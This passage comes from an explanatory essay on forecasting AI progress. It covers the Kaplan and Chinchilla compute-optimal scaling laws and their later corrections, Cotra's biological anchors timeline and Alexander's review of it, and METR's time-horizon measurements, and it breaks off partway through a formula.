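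Developers could also use the formulas to decide how to divide compute between model size and data. Training takes about six operations per parameter for every token, so C ≈ 6ND for N parameters and D tokens, and the same compute can train a large model on little text or a small one on a lot. Compute-optimal training uses the split that gives the lowest loss. Kaplan and colleagues wrote that "big models may be more important than big data." They found that the best model size grew as C^0.73 and the data as C^0.27. By that rule, a developer with a hundred times more compute should build a model about 29 times larger and train it on only 3.5 times as much text.

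Developers acted on this. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. By early 2022, the largest model of the same general design had 530 billion parameters but was trained on only 270 billion tokens.

### Chinchilla changes the split

At DeepMind, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, and estimated the best split in three ways. They looked for the lowest loss that any training run had reached at each level of compute, which gave an exponent for model size of 0.50. They also fixed nine compute budgets, varied the model size within each and located the bottom of the resulting valley, which gave 0.49. Finally, they fitted one formula to all the results and got 0.46:

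L(N, D) = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

*E* is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because nobody can fully predict what a person will write next. The second term is the loss added by the model's limited size, and the last is the loss added by limited training data.

A hundredfold increase in compute then calls for these changes:

| Estimate | Exponent for model size | Growth in model | Growth in data |
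|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan and colleagues | 0.73 | 29× | 3.5× |
| Hoffmann and colleagues, lowest loss across runs | 0.50 | 10× | 10× |
| Hoffmann and colleagues, fitted formula | 0.46 | 8× | 12× |

To test their advice, Hoffmann and colleagues trained a model called Chinchilla with the same compute as DeepMind's earlier Gopher. Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters, a quarter of Gopher's 280 billion, and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens instead of 300 billion. It scored 67.6 percent on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, compared with Gopher's 60.0 percent. On a different collection of 62 tasks, it did worse than Gopher on only four.

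A group of 73 forecasters had predicted that the best model's MMLU score would reach 57.1 percent by June 2022 and 63.4 percent by June 2023. Chinchilla passed the 2023 figure in March 2022, without a larger compute budget.

Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter became a rule of thumb. Under that rule, GPT-3's compute would have been better used to train a model of about 50 billion parameters on a trillion tokens.

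The correction also greatly strengthened one argument against scaling, the shortage of training text. At 20 tokens per parameter, the 10³⁵ FLOP run that Patel's sceptic had in mind needs about 6 × 10¹⁷ tokens. The 2020 formula gives a figure about 2,500 times smaller, so the apparent size of the shortage depends heavily on one fitted exponent.

### Why the two studies disagreed

Hoffmann and colleagues blamed the learning rate, the size of the adjustments to a model during training. Developers usually lower it towards the end of a run. Kaplan and colleagues had used the same long schedule for every model, so short runs stopped before the rate had come down and looked worse than they should have.

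This guess was reasonable but explained little. In *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024) reproduced the 2020 setup on two text collections and then changed it step by step, over more than 900 runs. Kaplan and colleagues had measured an exponent of 0.88, then adjusted it to 0.73 to account for an inefficient batch size (the amount of text a model reads between updates). Porian and colleagues started from the unadjusted 0.88.

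| Setup | Exponent for model size |
|---|---|
| Reproduction of the 2020 method | 0.84–0.86 |
| Counting the compute used by the model's last layer | 0.70–0.71 |
| Also shortening the warm-up, when the learning rate rises from zero | 0.60 |
| Also lowering the learning rate on a schedule matched to each run | 0.57 |
| Tuning the batch size and other settings for each model, with a constant learning rate | 0.50–0.52 |

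The omitted last layer accounted for about 10 percent of the compute in the larger models but about 90 percent in the smallest. The warm-up was harmless for big models but far too long for small ones, some of which would ideally have stopped training before it ended. Kaplan and colleagues were extrapolating from small models, where both errors were largest, so the errors changed the slope of the whole line.

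*Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (Pearce and Song, 2024) reached the same conclusion mostly through algebra. The 2020 study had left out the parameters that turn tokens into numbers, because this made the trend look cleaner. Pearce and Song left the same parameters out of Hoffmann's formula, restricted it to the 2020 range of model sizes and got exponents of 0.74 to 0.78. They then trained five tiny models and found an exponent of 0.49 when they counted all parameters and 0.74 when they left those parameters out. The two groups give different weight to the warm-up, partly because Porian and colleagues set out to explain an exponent of 0.88, while Pearce and Song set out to explain one of 0.73. Both agree that the learning-rate schedule was not the main cause.

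Kaplan and colleagues had noticed that their own laws contradicted each other. If data grew as slowly as they advised, loss could fall only as about C^−0.03 under the data law, but the compute law predicted C^−0.050. They estimated that the compute law would start to predict a lower loss than the data law allowed at around 10⁴ petaflop/s-days, or 9 × 10²³ FLOP, give or take a factor of ten. That is less than three times the compute of GPT-3. They conjectured that models might by then have extracted all the reliable information in text.

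A more mundane explanation was that the recommended split was wrong. If data instead grows as C^0.5, the data law allows loss to fall as C^−0.048, and the contradiction almost disappears. Kaplan and colleagues also knew of a 2017 study in which data requirements grew faster than model size, the opposite of their result. These warning signs were visible in 2020, though the right explanation is much easier to pick now that we have Chinchilla's results.

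### A fault in the correction, and what the first error cost

The 2022 paper had an error of its own. Besiroglu and Erdil, the forecasters with the long timelines, worked with two colleagues at Epoch AI to check the fitted formula. They didn't have the original data, so they took one of the paper's graphs, read off the position of each point and converted its colour into a loss. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 usable points this way and refitted the formula:

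L(N, D) = 1.82 + 482 / N^0.348 + 2085 / D^0.366

Refitting the formula raised the exponent for the best model size from 0.454 to 0.513, in line with Hoffmann's other two estimates. At Chinchilla's scale, the published formula implied about 70 training tokens per parameter, while the refitted formula implies about 20, the ratio DeepMind used to train the model.

One clue was that the original estimate had a stated range of only 0.454 to 0.455, which Besiroglu and colleagues calculated would take about 600,000 training runs. One of the 2022 paper's lead authors confirmed that the cause was a fitting program that stopped too early because it averaged the errors instead of adding them up. The paper also printed the fitted data exponent, 0.2849, as 0.28, and this rounding alone inflated the data term by 13 percent at a typical data size.

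We can use the refitted formula to estimate how much compute the 2020 advice wasted. The formula predicts a loss of 2.00 for Gopher and 1.97 for Chinchilla. A run that divided its compute well between model size and data could have matched Gopher's loss with a little under half the compute. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, the wasted compute is equivalent to a delay of four or five months. At fourfold growth, the delay is about seven months.

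The compute wasted by following the 2020 formula would have risen quickly with scale. For a budget of 10²⁶ FLOP, the formula recommends a model of roughly 35 trillion parameters, while 20 tokens per parameter implies about 0.9 trillion. If the refitted formula still holds at that scale, the larger model would waste all but a fortieth of its compute. That is equivalent to losing 1.6 years of progress if compute grows tenfold a year, or 2.7 years if it grows fourfold. Nobody built such a model, because developers stopped following the 2020 formula after 2022. Many now train smaller models on even more text than the 20-token rule recommends, since smaller models are cheaper to run.

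This was a quantitative error, even though Hoffmann's formula has a term, *E*, that the 2020 laws lack, and adding a term usually indicates a qualitative error. Kaplan and colleagues had already said that their trends must level off because text is partly unpredictable, but they left the term out because their data showed no levelling. Including it changes how fast loss falls and where it stops, but does not imply that a model near that floor would lack any particular ability.

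The exact formula could still be improved. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026) fitted both versions to runs that kept data in a fixed proportion to model size, then tested them on other proportions. On average, Hoffmann's version explained 78 percent of the variation in loss, and the 2020 version explained 50 percent. Even the better formula can be unreliable for kinds of training run it was not fitted to.

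### The scaling paradox

The curves are reliable enough to be useful, but they can also make scaling look very inefficient, as the philosopher Toby Ord argued in Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025). If loss falls as C^−0.05, where C is compute, halving it means doubling the compute 20 times, because 1/0.05 is 20. That is a factor of 2²⁰, or about a million. This is hard to see on a graph with logarithmic axes, where the relation appears as a straight line. In Ord's view, better algorithms don't solve the problem, since they reduce the compute needed to reach any given loss but not the factor by which compute must grow to halve it.

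The factor of a million assumes that the whole loss can be removed. It fits Ord's example of a fall from 6 to 3, but no amount of compute or intelligence could achieve another halving, to 1.5, because the refitted formula has a floor of 1.82. The two studies used different text and tokens, so the comparison is only illustrative.

A more useful measure is how quickly the removable part of the loss shrinks as compute (C) grows. On Hoffmann's data, Pearce and Song find that it shrinks as C^−0.155 with the original fit and C^−0.178 with the refitted one. Halving it then takes 50 to 90 times the compute, which is still a large increase but far less than a million times. By Ord's figures, GPT-3 and GPT-4 each used about 70 times as much compute as the model before, so a step of that size would remove roughly half of the remaining removable loss if the compute were divided well between model size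 and data.

Ord also pointed out that the loss curve in the Chinchilla paper bends, so each further improvement takes more compute than a power law would predict. He took this as a sign of even worse scaling. But a floor on the loss produces the same bend, because total loss must flatten as the removable part approaches zero.

The more important reply is that small drops in loss can bring large gains in ability. Branwen made this point in theory with the pronoun example, and Chinchilla is a practical case. The refitted formula puts Chinchilla's loss only 1.3 percent below Gopher's, yet its error rate on MMLU was almost a fifth lower, at 32.4 percent compared with 40.0. Some of that improvement may have come from other changes, such as a better training algorithm.

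Ord accepts that the practical effects of AI may scale much better than its technical scores. He thinks leading developers were impressed by the curves because they saw how far spending could still rise and how much a system able to replace most human labour would be worth. He says the laws demonstrate "poor but predictable scaling". For forecasting dates, the predictability matters more than the poor scaling, because a forecaster can account for a large compute requirement that is known in advance. GPT-4 was trained with 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, more than twenty times the compute at which Kaplan and colleagues thought their laws would break down, and OpenAI's later models reached even lower loss.

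### From loss to tasks

Kaplan and colleagues warned in 2020 that smooth progress in loss might hide what look like qualitative changes in ability. In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues used the word "emergent" for abilities that small models lack and larger ones have, and that nobody could predict by extending the small models' scores. Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that many of these jumps in ability came from how researchers scored the answers.

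All-or-nothing scoring can make steady improvement look like a sudden jump. Suppose a model must get all ten steps of a problem right. At 50 percent accuracy per step, it solves the problem 0.1 percent of the time. At 80 percent it succeeds 11 percent of the time, and at 95 percent it succeeds 60 percent of the time. A score that gives partial credit, such as the probability a model assigns to the correct answer, would show the earlier progress. But partial credit is little help to someone who needs the whole answer, or to a forecaster who wants to know when models will provide it.

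A Stanford experiment reported in *Hinted Scaling Laws* (van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) supports the view that underlying progress is gradual. It used Delphi, a family of models trained with budgets from 3 × 10¹⁸ to 10²³ FLOP. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, every model below 10²² FLOP scored between 0.5 and 2 percent, so the scores alone showed almost no progress over more than three orders of magnitude of compute. The largest model scored 25.9 percent.

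The researchers then gave the models hints. In one version they showed a worked solution with some of its words hidden. With half the words visible, every model from 9 × 10¹⁸ FLOP upwards scored above 7 percent. Accuracy rose smoothly with model scale and the amount of help. The researchers fitted a single S-shaped curve relating accuracy to both variables, then set the help to zero to forecast how larger models would do on their own.

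The Delphi forecast used a different kind of hint, in which a stronger model that could see the solution influenced each word of the answer. Using only models trained with up to 10²⁰ FLOP, the forecast predicted the score of the 10²³ FLOP model to within 3 percentage points. An ordinary curve fitted to scores without hints was 13 points too low, and still 12 points too low when it included models of up to 10²² FLOP. Across several model families and three tests, hints reduced the median prediction error from 21 points to 4.3. In the worst case, the ordinary method predicted from two small models that a larger one would score close to 100 percent, but it scored 12 percent.

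These results are impressive for a problem that had looked hopeless, but they come from backtests. van Adrichem and colleagues chose the shape of their curve after examining whole model families, including the large models they later held out. The Delphi forecasts also depended on repeated training runs. With only the original run at each budget, the average error rose from 3.3 points to 10.2. Above all, the method needs correct worked solutions, so it can forecast when a model will solve problems that people have already solved, but not when it will solve open research problems.

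The same study gives a reason for caution about loss itself. For each of two hard tests, the researchers took seven models with nearly identical scores close to zero and ranked them by how well they predicted the reference solutions. The ranking's agreement with the true order, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, was 0.33 on a mathematics contest and −0.05 on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very difficult academic questions. The researchers deliberately chose close comparisons, so the result does not overturn the broad link between loss and ability, but it suggests that forecasters can't use small differences in loss to tell which model is nearer to solving a hard task.

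Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, asked how well a developer can expect a model to perform with a given pre-training budget after all later training. They collected results for about 5,000 models and tested roughly 2,000 more. For each of six tests, they drew an S-shaped boundary that 98 percent of models should score below at a given level of compute. They fitted each boundary to models from one period and checked it against models from the next.

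On average, the share of new models below the boundary missed the 98 percent target by 2.2 percentage points, compared with 3.6 for a flat line that ignored compute. Even the smaller error is large, because only 2 percent of models were supposed to beat the boundary. Falling 2.2 points short of the target would mean that about twice as many did. The main checks also looked only about three months ahead and stayed within the range of compute already covered, so they provide little evidence about much larger models.

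On four of the six tests the boundary barely moved between periods, but on hard mathematics problems it kept rising. Zhang and colleagues estimated the best score a 13-billion-parameter model could reach at the start and end of their data. The estimate rose from 3 to 94 percent in mathematics, and from 15 to 52 percent on a harder version of MMLU, which depends more on knowledge. Some models may have seen test questions in training, although a check on a related mathematics contest found no clear evidence of this.

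A forecaster who treated the early mathematics scores as the limit for models of that size would have concluded that high scores required far larger models. That forecast had no term for improvements in method, including reinforcement learning. The mistake is still quantitative under the amended test, because models reached the ability sooner and with less scale than the curve implied. But it was much larger than the mistake over Chinchilla, and a more accurate loss curve would not have prevented it.

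## The 2020 biological anchors forecast

Anyone forecasting when human-level AI will arrive also has to guess how fast methods will improve, and the best-known forecast of the early 2020s assumed a rate that was far too low. In 2020 the foundation Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, asked its researcher Ajeya Cotra, who is now at METR, when human-level AI would arrive. Her draft was 169 pages long, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* (2022). The report, known as Bio Anchors because it uses biology to estimate the compute required, put the median date at about 2050.

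### From brains to a date

In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, Cotra (2020) estimated when transformative AI might arrive. She used the term for AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did, and pictured economic growth rising from about 3 percent a year to about 30 percent. Her model first estimates how much compute it would take to train such a system with the methods of 2020, and then when a developer could afford that much.

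She took the human brain to perform about 10¹⁵ FLOP a second. Human designs seemed somewhat worse than nature's, so she assumed that a transformative model would need ten times as many. Judging by the neural networks of the time, a model of that size would have about 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters. The compute needed to train it is then:

training compute = F × H × K × P^α

*F* is the number of operations the model performs in a subjective second, the time the model takes to process what a person would process in one second. *P* is the number of parameters, and *K* × *P*^α is the number of training examples. Cotra set α at 0.8, based largely on the 2020 scaling laws, and used 1,700 for *K* in a worked example. *H* is the effective horizon length, or how long the model must act before it is possible to tell during training whether a change has made it better or worse. This is about a second for predicting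 the next word and might be months for learning a new profession.

With a horizon of one year, these central values give about 2 × 10³⁸ FLOP. With a horizon of one second they give about 6 × 10³⁰, some thirty million times less. Cotra called the horizon her biggest source of uncertainty, and she split the brain-sized network into three cases with different horizons. She added three other anchors and gave each a weight:

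| Anchor | Assumption | Median compute with 2020 methods (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Training resembles a person growing up | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Short horizon | Brain-sized network, horizon of about half a minute | 10³¹ | 20% |
| Genome | As many parameters as the human genome has bytes, horizon of years | 3 × 10³³ | 10% |
| Medium horizon | Brain-sized network, horizon of about nine hours | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
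| Long horizon | Brain-sized network, horizon of about a year | 10³⁸ | 15% |
| Evolution | Training repeats the work of natural selection | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| None of these | More compute than any anchor predicts | – | 10% |

For the lifetime anchor, Cotra multiplied the brain's 10¹⁵ FLOP a second by the billion seconds in 32 years and got 10²⁴ FLOP. She then raised this a thousandfold, partly because models need far more data than people do. The result was 10²⁷ FLOP, the same figure Christiano gave Patel three years later using similar reasoning. But companies could already have afforded training runs not far below that level, and none had produced transformative AI, so Cotra cut the probability of very low compute requirements. This moved the median to 10²⁸ FLOP.

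The evolution anchor adds up the computation in all animal brains since the first neurons appeared, about 10¹⁶ seconds ago. Cotra assumed that about 10²¹ animals were alive at any moment and that each brain performed about 10,000 FLOP a second, roughly as much as the brain of a nematode, a tiny worm.

According to Epoch AI's summary of the second half of the model, Cotra expected a rapid scale-up until 2025. After that, spending on the largest training run would double every two years until it reached 1 percent of the largest country's GDP. The price of compute would halve about every 2.5 years, and better algorithms would halve the required compute every two to three years. She capped the gains from hardware and algorithms. Multiplied together, the rates after 2025 imply that effective compute grows 2.4-fold to 2.6-fold a year.

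The model gave transformative AI an 8 percent chance of arriving before 2030, 47 percent before 2050 and 78 percent before 2100. Its median was 2052, which Cotra rounded to 2050 to avoid suggesting too much precision.

### The revision of 2022

In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (Cotra, 2022), she moved her median to 2040, with a 15 percent chance by 2030 and a 60 percent chance by 2050.

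Her main reason was that she now required less of the AI system. She had pictured one that could do almost everything a remote worker can, especially scientific research. She now thought that automating most AI research would be enough, because the resulting systems could quickly build better ones. It also seemed possible for models to learn programming with short horizons, so she put more weight on the anchors that required less compute. She also found that she had underestimated, by nearly a factor of ten, how much compute a dollar bought in 2020.

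Chinchilla, by contrast, moved Cotra's date later. She had set the model's size by comparison with the brain and then estimated how much data it needed. Hoffmann and colleagues' result implied that a model of that size needed more data, and so more compute. Some readers of the update found it perverse that a discovery that made training more efficient should delay the forecast. They had a point, since the calculation only makes sense if developers need a brain-sized model.

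She also wrote that she "didn't put very much thought into" her trend lines for spending, hardware and algorithms. She expected faster growth than they implied, because profitable AI would attract more research money and might do some of the research itself.

### Alexander's diagnosis

In February 2026 Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, reviewed the forecast in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*. He thought most of its premises had held up. AI had improved mainly because companies built enormous data centres, and Cotra had been close on both spending and chip prices. Better methods had multiplied the effect of compute, as she had assumed. But effective compute had grown 10.7-fold a year, while she had expected about 3.6-fold.

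The 10.7 figure combines yearly growth of 3.6-fold in physical compute and 3.0-fold from better methods. (The physical figure equals Cotra's total, apparently by coincidence.) Cotra assumed only about a 1.3-fold yearly gain from methods. On a logarithmic scale, the relevant one for the date, methods account for about three quarters of the shortfall in her forecast. Most of the rest comes from developers training for longer, which she left out.

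She based her figure for methods on a single 2020 study by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown. They took six image classifiers dating from 2012 to 2019 and trained each until it matched AlexNet, the leading classifier of 2012, on ImageNet, a standard set of pictures. The newest needed about 44 times less compute than AlexNet had, so the compute required halved about every 16 months, a gain of about 1.7-fold a year.

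Cotra then slowed this rate to a halving every two or three years. She reasoned that researchers had been working directly on ImageNet, whereas nobody could yet work directly on transformative AI, which might also require progress on several separate problems. She said there was "massive room for judgment" in this adjustment. In a passage Alexander quotes, she also wrote, "I have done very little research into algorithmic progress trends."

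Even without the adjustment, the study's rate would have been much too low. Alexander says later research found progress up to ten times faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, where researchers have already made the simple improvements. Matching a 2012 classifier was an easy task by 2019. There was some warning of this at the time, since Hernandez and Brown had also found faster gains for some language and game-playing systems, as a reader of Cotra's update pointed out. But Cotra knew of only one other attempt to measure algorithmic progress across fields, from 2013, and Christiano's summary of it suggested a slightly slower pace than the ImageNet study. She could have known that the input was weak, but she had little evidence that the right figure was threefold.

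Alexander took his growth rates from a report card on a model that Tom Davidson published in 2023. The model extends Cotra's framework to let AI speed up AI research. In *Takeoff speeds update*, Crox (2025) replaced Davidson's growth rates with newer estimates from Epoch AI. Crox's figures differ by more than Alexander's. Effective compute grows about 12-fold a year in the update, compared with 2.5-fold in Davidson's original settings.

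### The sum for twelve orders of magnitude

Alexander puts the gap between the AI of 2020 and the target at about twelve orders of magnitude, roughly the distance from GPT-3 to the medium-horizon anchor. The formula for arrival dates gives 12 / log₁₀(3.6), or 21.6 years, at 3.6-fold annual growth and 11.7 years at 10.7-fold annual growth.

| Yearly growth in effective compute | Where the rate comes from | Years to cross | Date, from mid-2020 |
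|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5× | Davidson's original settings, according to Crox | 30.2 | 2050 |
| 3.6× | Cotra's expectation, according to Alexander | 21.6 | 2042 |
| 4.7× | The same, with the unadjusted ImageNet rate | 18.0 | 2038 |
| 8.3× | The same, with methods improving 3.0-fold a year | 13.1 | 2033 |
| 10.7× | Alexander's corrected rate | 11.7 | 2032 |

Correcting only the estimate for methods removes more than eight of the ten years between the dates that Alexander's two rates give, which supports his emphasis on that estimate. But the 3.6-fold rate gives 2042, ten years earlier than Cotra's model. Much of the difference comes from her slower rates after 2025. The same calculation with 2.5-fold growth gives 2050, so Alexander's 3.6 may include the faster growth she expected before 2025.

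The sum also replaces the model's spread of requirements, which covers more than ten orders of magnitude, with a single value. It leaves out the 10 percent chance that no anchor is high enough, as well as Cotra's limits on growth. For the medium-horizon anchor, she capped the reduction from better algorithms at a factor of 1,000. If algorithms improved threefold a year, the model would reach that cap in a little over six years, so anyone correcting the rate would have to raise the cap too.

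Physical compute may not keep growing at its recent pace either. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* points out that OpenAI and Anthropic have been able to increase their compute faster than the world's total supply has grown because they started with a small share of it. Once they use much more of it, their growth will depend on how quickly the world builds chips and data centres, and companies already spend close to $1 trillion a year on them.

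### What Crox had to change

Alexander writes that Davidson's model gives 2030 with Epoch's numbers, but in Crox's account the new growth rates alone move the date for full automation of the economy only from about 2040 to late 2034. Crox also cut the compute required from 10³⁶ to 2 × 10³² FLOP in terms of 2022 methods. That cut alone moves the date to 2032, so it matters more than the change in growth. Both changes together give late 2028. Crox then allowed for growth to slow down and settled on an average of about 2030.

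Crox got the lower requirement by estimating that the AI systems of late 2024 could automate about 2.5 percent of the tasks in AI research, then counting upwards from there. In Davidson's model, going from 1 percent to 100 percent takes about six orders of magnitude more effective compute. Crox admits that the starting percentage is "hard to ground empirically", although results from METR suggested that AI could do some research tasks that take people between half an hour and a few hours. Nobody could have made this correction in 2020, because it depends on seeing what later systems could do.

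The growth correction also differs for Davidson's model, whose original settings had physical compute growing about 1.9-fold a year, while Crox used Epoch's figure of four- to fivefold. The error in physical compute was therefore about as large as the error in methods, so Alexander's diagnosis fits Cotra's model better than Davidson's.

Alexander argues that, with twelve orders of magnitude to cross, the choice between anchors matters much less than the growth rate. But the compute requirement only looks unimportant when growth is very fast, because the short- and long-horizon anchors are seven orders of magnitude apart. Closing that gap would take almost 13 years at 3.6-fold annual growth, and nearly seven even at 10.7-fold.

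Even the threefold gain from methods is uncertain. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* uses the same figure for how much cheaper models become to develop each year. But the 44-fold gain over six years in Patel and Han's small experiments is only 1.9-fold a year. If that rate is right, effective compute grew about 6.8-fold a year, and the twelve orders of magnitude would take more than 14 years.

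Small experiments like those could understate progress, since some methods help only at large scale. Crox's example is the transformer, which beats older designs in large models but does worse in small ones. Other improvements work for one family of models but not the next, which would make measured progress too high. Crox also acknowledges that better algorithms may not act as a simple multiplier on compute. Cotra's figure for methods was too low on any of these estimates, but how much too low depends on which one is right.

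### Was the method sound?

Eliezer Yudkowsky thought the method would have failed even with different inputs. As Alexander describes the argument, Yudkowsky saw no reason to think that the biological quantities were related to the compute AI would need. He also expected a new kind of AI method to make the calculation irrelevant, much as aeroplanes that nobody could build in 1900 were possible by 1920. He thought Cotra's date was too late because either deep learning would pay off quickly or researchers would find something better well before the 2050s.

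Alexander thinks Yudkowsky was right about the direction, but doesn't think the change of method Yudkowsky predicted has happened, since progress has mostly followed measurable trends. Critics on LessWrong replied that it has happened, because newer models can improve their answers by computing for longer before they respond. If this change only brought the same abilities sooner, Cotra's error would still be quantitative under the test used so far.

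The same critics attacked how Cotra combined her guesses. Multiplying rough estimates can work because errors in random directions partly cancel. If five estimates are each off by about a factor of two, their product is typically off by less than a factor of five. But every estimate has to be roughly right, and the horizons Cotra considered plausible ran from one second to 32 years, a range of nine orders of magnitude. The critics took the nematodes as a sign that the whole procedure was unrealistic.

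Alexander answers that the extreme anchors roughly cancel, and that using only the medium one would barely change the median. This is a fair defence of the median, because the argument for a brain-sized network doesn't depend on nematodes. But the horizon is still a guess, and it determines where the middle of the range lies.

Recent measurements of how long a task AI can complete don't settle which anchor is right. Alexander argues that the short-horizon anchor is ruled out because AI can already do tasks that take people seconds without being transformative. But Cotra's horizon is the length of experience needed to evaluate a change to the model during training, not the length of the task the trained model can complete. She explicitly allowed that skills learned over short horizons might carry over to longer ones. If a model trained mostly on short problems can then do hours of work, that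 is, if anything, evidence for the short-horizon anchor.

Nostalgebraist, the blogger cited earlier as nost, argued more narrowly that the model looked elaborate but its result mostly restated an assumption that computing would keep getting cheaper. Alexander disagrees about hardware but agrees that the result could depend on one or two weakly supported numbers. One of these is the estimate of algorithmic progress, which relied on a single study of image classifiers and which Nostalgebraist had mentioned almost as an aside. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, had also expected faster algorithmic progress. He thought Cotra's forecast was overconfident because it used fixed values for algorithmic progress and chip prices instead of ranges that change over time.

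Hobbhahn's criticism has held up well. Cotra's model gave less than a 10 percent chance to dates as early as the median Alexander found in 2026, and treating the growth rates as uncertain would have made early dates more likely. Hadshar (2023), in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, reported that people with strong forecasting records differed substantially from Cotra on the inputs for hardware costs, spending and algorithmic efficiency.

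A commenter on Astral Codex Ten suggested that the forecast might have had to sound reasonable, and that if Cotra had used a higher estimate of algorithmic progress, she would have adjusted something else to compensate. The commenter meant motivated reasoning, not deliberate deceit. Alexander replied that she had little freedom, because there was really only one study to use and most of her other inputs were about right. The commenter pointed to her 2022 revision, which moved the date by a decade without directly raising the estimate of algorithmic progress.

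That shows she could have reached other answers. Kokotajlo later said that he had done so around the time the report appeared, when he went through the spreadsheet, changed each input to the value he thought right, and got a median of about 2030. Yudkowsky took this as a further reason to distrust the model, since one that can give either 2030 or 2050 may just return the intuitions people put into it. Kokotajlo said that working with the model had changed his intuitions.

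This doesn't show that Cotra chose her inputs to get a respectable date. Her 2022 update describes pressures in both directions. Large revisions might make her earlier views look unreasonable, but most of her social circle believed in short timelines, and she had constantly heard that hers were too long. The episode does show that the model did little to narrow the answer before anyone had good measurements of its inputs, though it was still better than a bare guess because people could later find which number was wrong.

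Holden Karnofsky, then one of Open Philanthropy's leaders, defended a more modest use of the report in Cold Takes' *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*. On his reading, the anchors were meant to give a plausible range, not to identify a year. The report supported the view that transformative AI this century was likely, when that was far from generally accepted. It was much less useful as a guide to how soon transformative AI might come, because it gave so little probability to the years before 2031.

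### A corrected forecast without an outcome

Nobody has yet shown that human-level AI has arrived, so the corrected model has not passed a test against events. Alexander says that its date of 2030 "matches the current vibes", but agreement with current opinion is weak evidence, especially because Crox set the required compute partly by judging how capable recent systems were, and the same impressions shape that opinion. Crox's most aggressive scenario has AI able to automate every task by the end of 2026, and with a few weeks left there is no sign of that.

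Most of Anthropic's models this year were trained with at most about 10²⁶ FLOP. If methods have improved threefold a year since 2020, matching a 2026 model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP would have taken about 7 × 10²⁸ FLOP with 2020 methods. That is already above the median for the lifetime anchor, to which Cotra gave a weight of only 5 percent. If effective compute keeps growing 10.7-fold a year, such models would reach the short-horizon anchor around the start of 2029, the medium-horizon anchor in 2032 and the long-horizon anchor in late 2035. If physical compute grew only as fast as Cotra expected after 2025, they would reach the medium-horizon anchor in 2034 instead.

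## Forecast dates from AI 2027 to November 2026

Cotra estimated the distance to human-level AI from the size of a brain. The AI Futures Project, the research group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, has mostly estimated it from the work AI systems can already do. Its forecasters, who include Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Brendan Halstead, revise their dates every few months and explain what changed. This makes their errors unusually easy to trace, provided that one keeps four milestones apart:

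| Milestone | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | AI that does the coding work of an AI company's best engineer, much faster and more cheaply |
| Automated coder | The leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software |
| Superhuman AI researcher | An AI company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI |
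| Top-expert-dominating AI | AI at least as good as the top human experts at virtually all intellectual tasks |

*AI 2027* used the superhuman coder, and the later forecasts use the other three. A company with an automated coder may still find its engineers useful and prefer to keep both. The term only requires that the company would lose more by giving up the AI than by dismissing the engineers.

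### How METR measures a time horizon

Most of these forecasts relied on METR's time horizons. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the measure and found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt each task, and takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts as the task's length. Where it has no reliable times, it uses expert estimates or times from its own quality checks. An AI agent then tries each task six times. METR fits a curve to the results:

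p = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here *p* is the agent's chance of success, *t* is the time the task takes a person, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is 50 percent, so *h* is the 50 percent time horizon. The 80 percent horizon is the shorter task length at which the chance is 80 percent on the same curve. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) reported, when METR released the figures, that OpenAI's GPT-5 had a 50 percent horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80 percent horizon of 25 minutes.

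Tasks as long as a model's 50 percent horizon can have very different success rates. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The horizon measures how long tasks take people, not how long an agent works on them, and agents usually finish several times faster. The people METR times are new to the project, so a two-hour task is one that a freelancer could do in two hours, while someone who knew the code might need much less.

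ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, tested how much the results depend on the human times, which METR treats as exact. Doubling times changed by less than 10 percent in every variation. The horizons themselves were more sensitive. Counting people's failed attempts raised them by 28 to 47 percent, and a systematic error as large as the spread between individuals would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time could still be biased if METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people, because it would then have understated how long those tasks take. ErnestScribbler did not have the data to check this.

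Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, questioned whether each doubling of the time horizon is equally hard. Across 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, tasks that took people 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally difficult for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold gains. Outside that range, difficulty rose steadily with the logarithm of human time. The problem affects the historical trend more than extrapolations from today's models, because horizons passed 30 minutes long ago.

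### From a horizon to a date

If horizons keep doubling at a constant rate, a forecaster can calculate when they will reach a given threshold:

months to threshold = doubling time × log₂(required horizon / present horizon)

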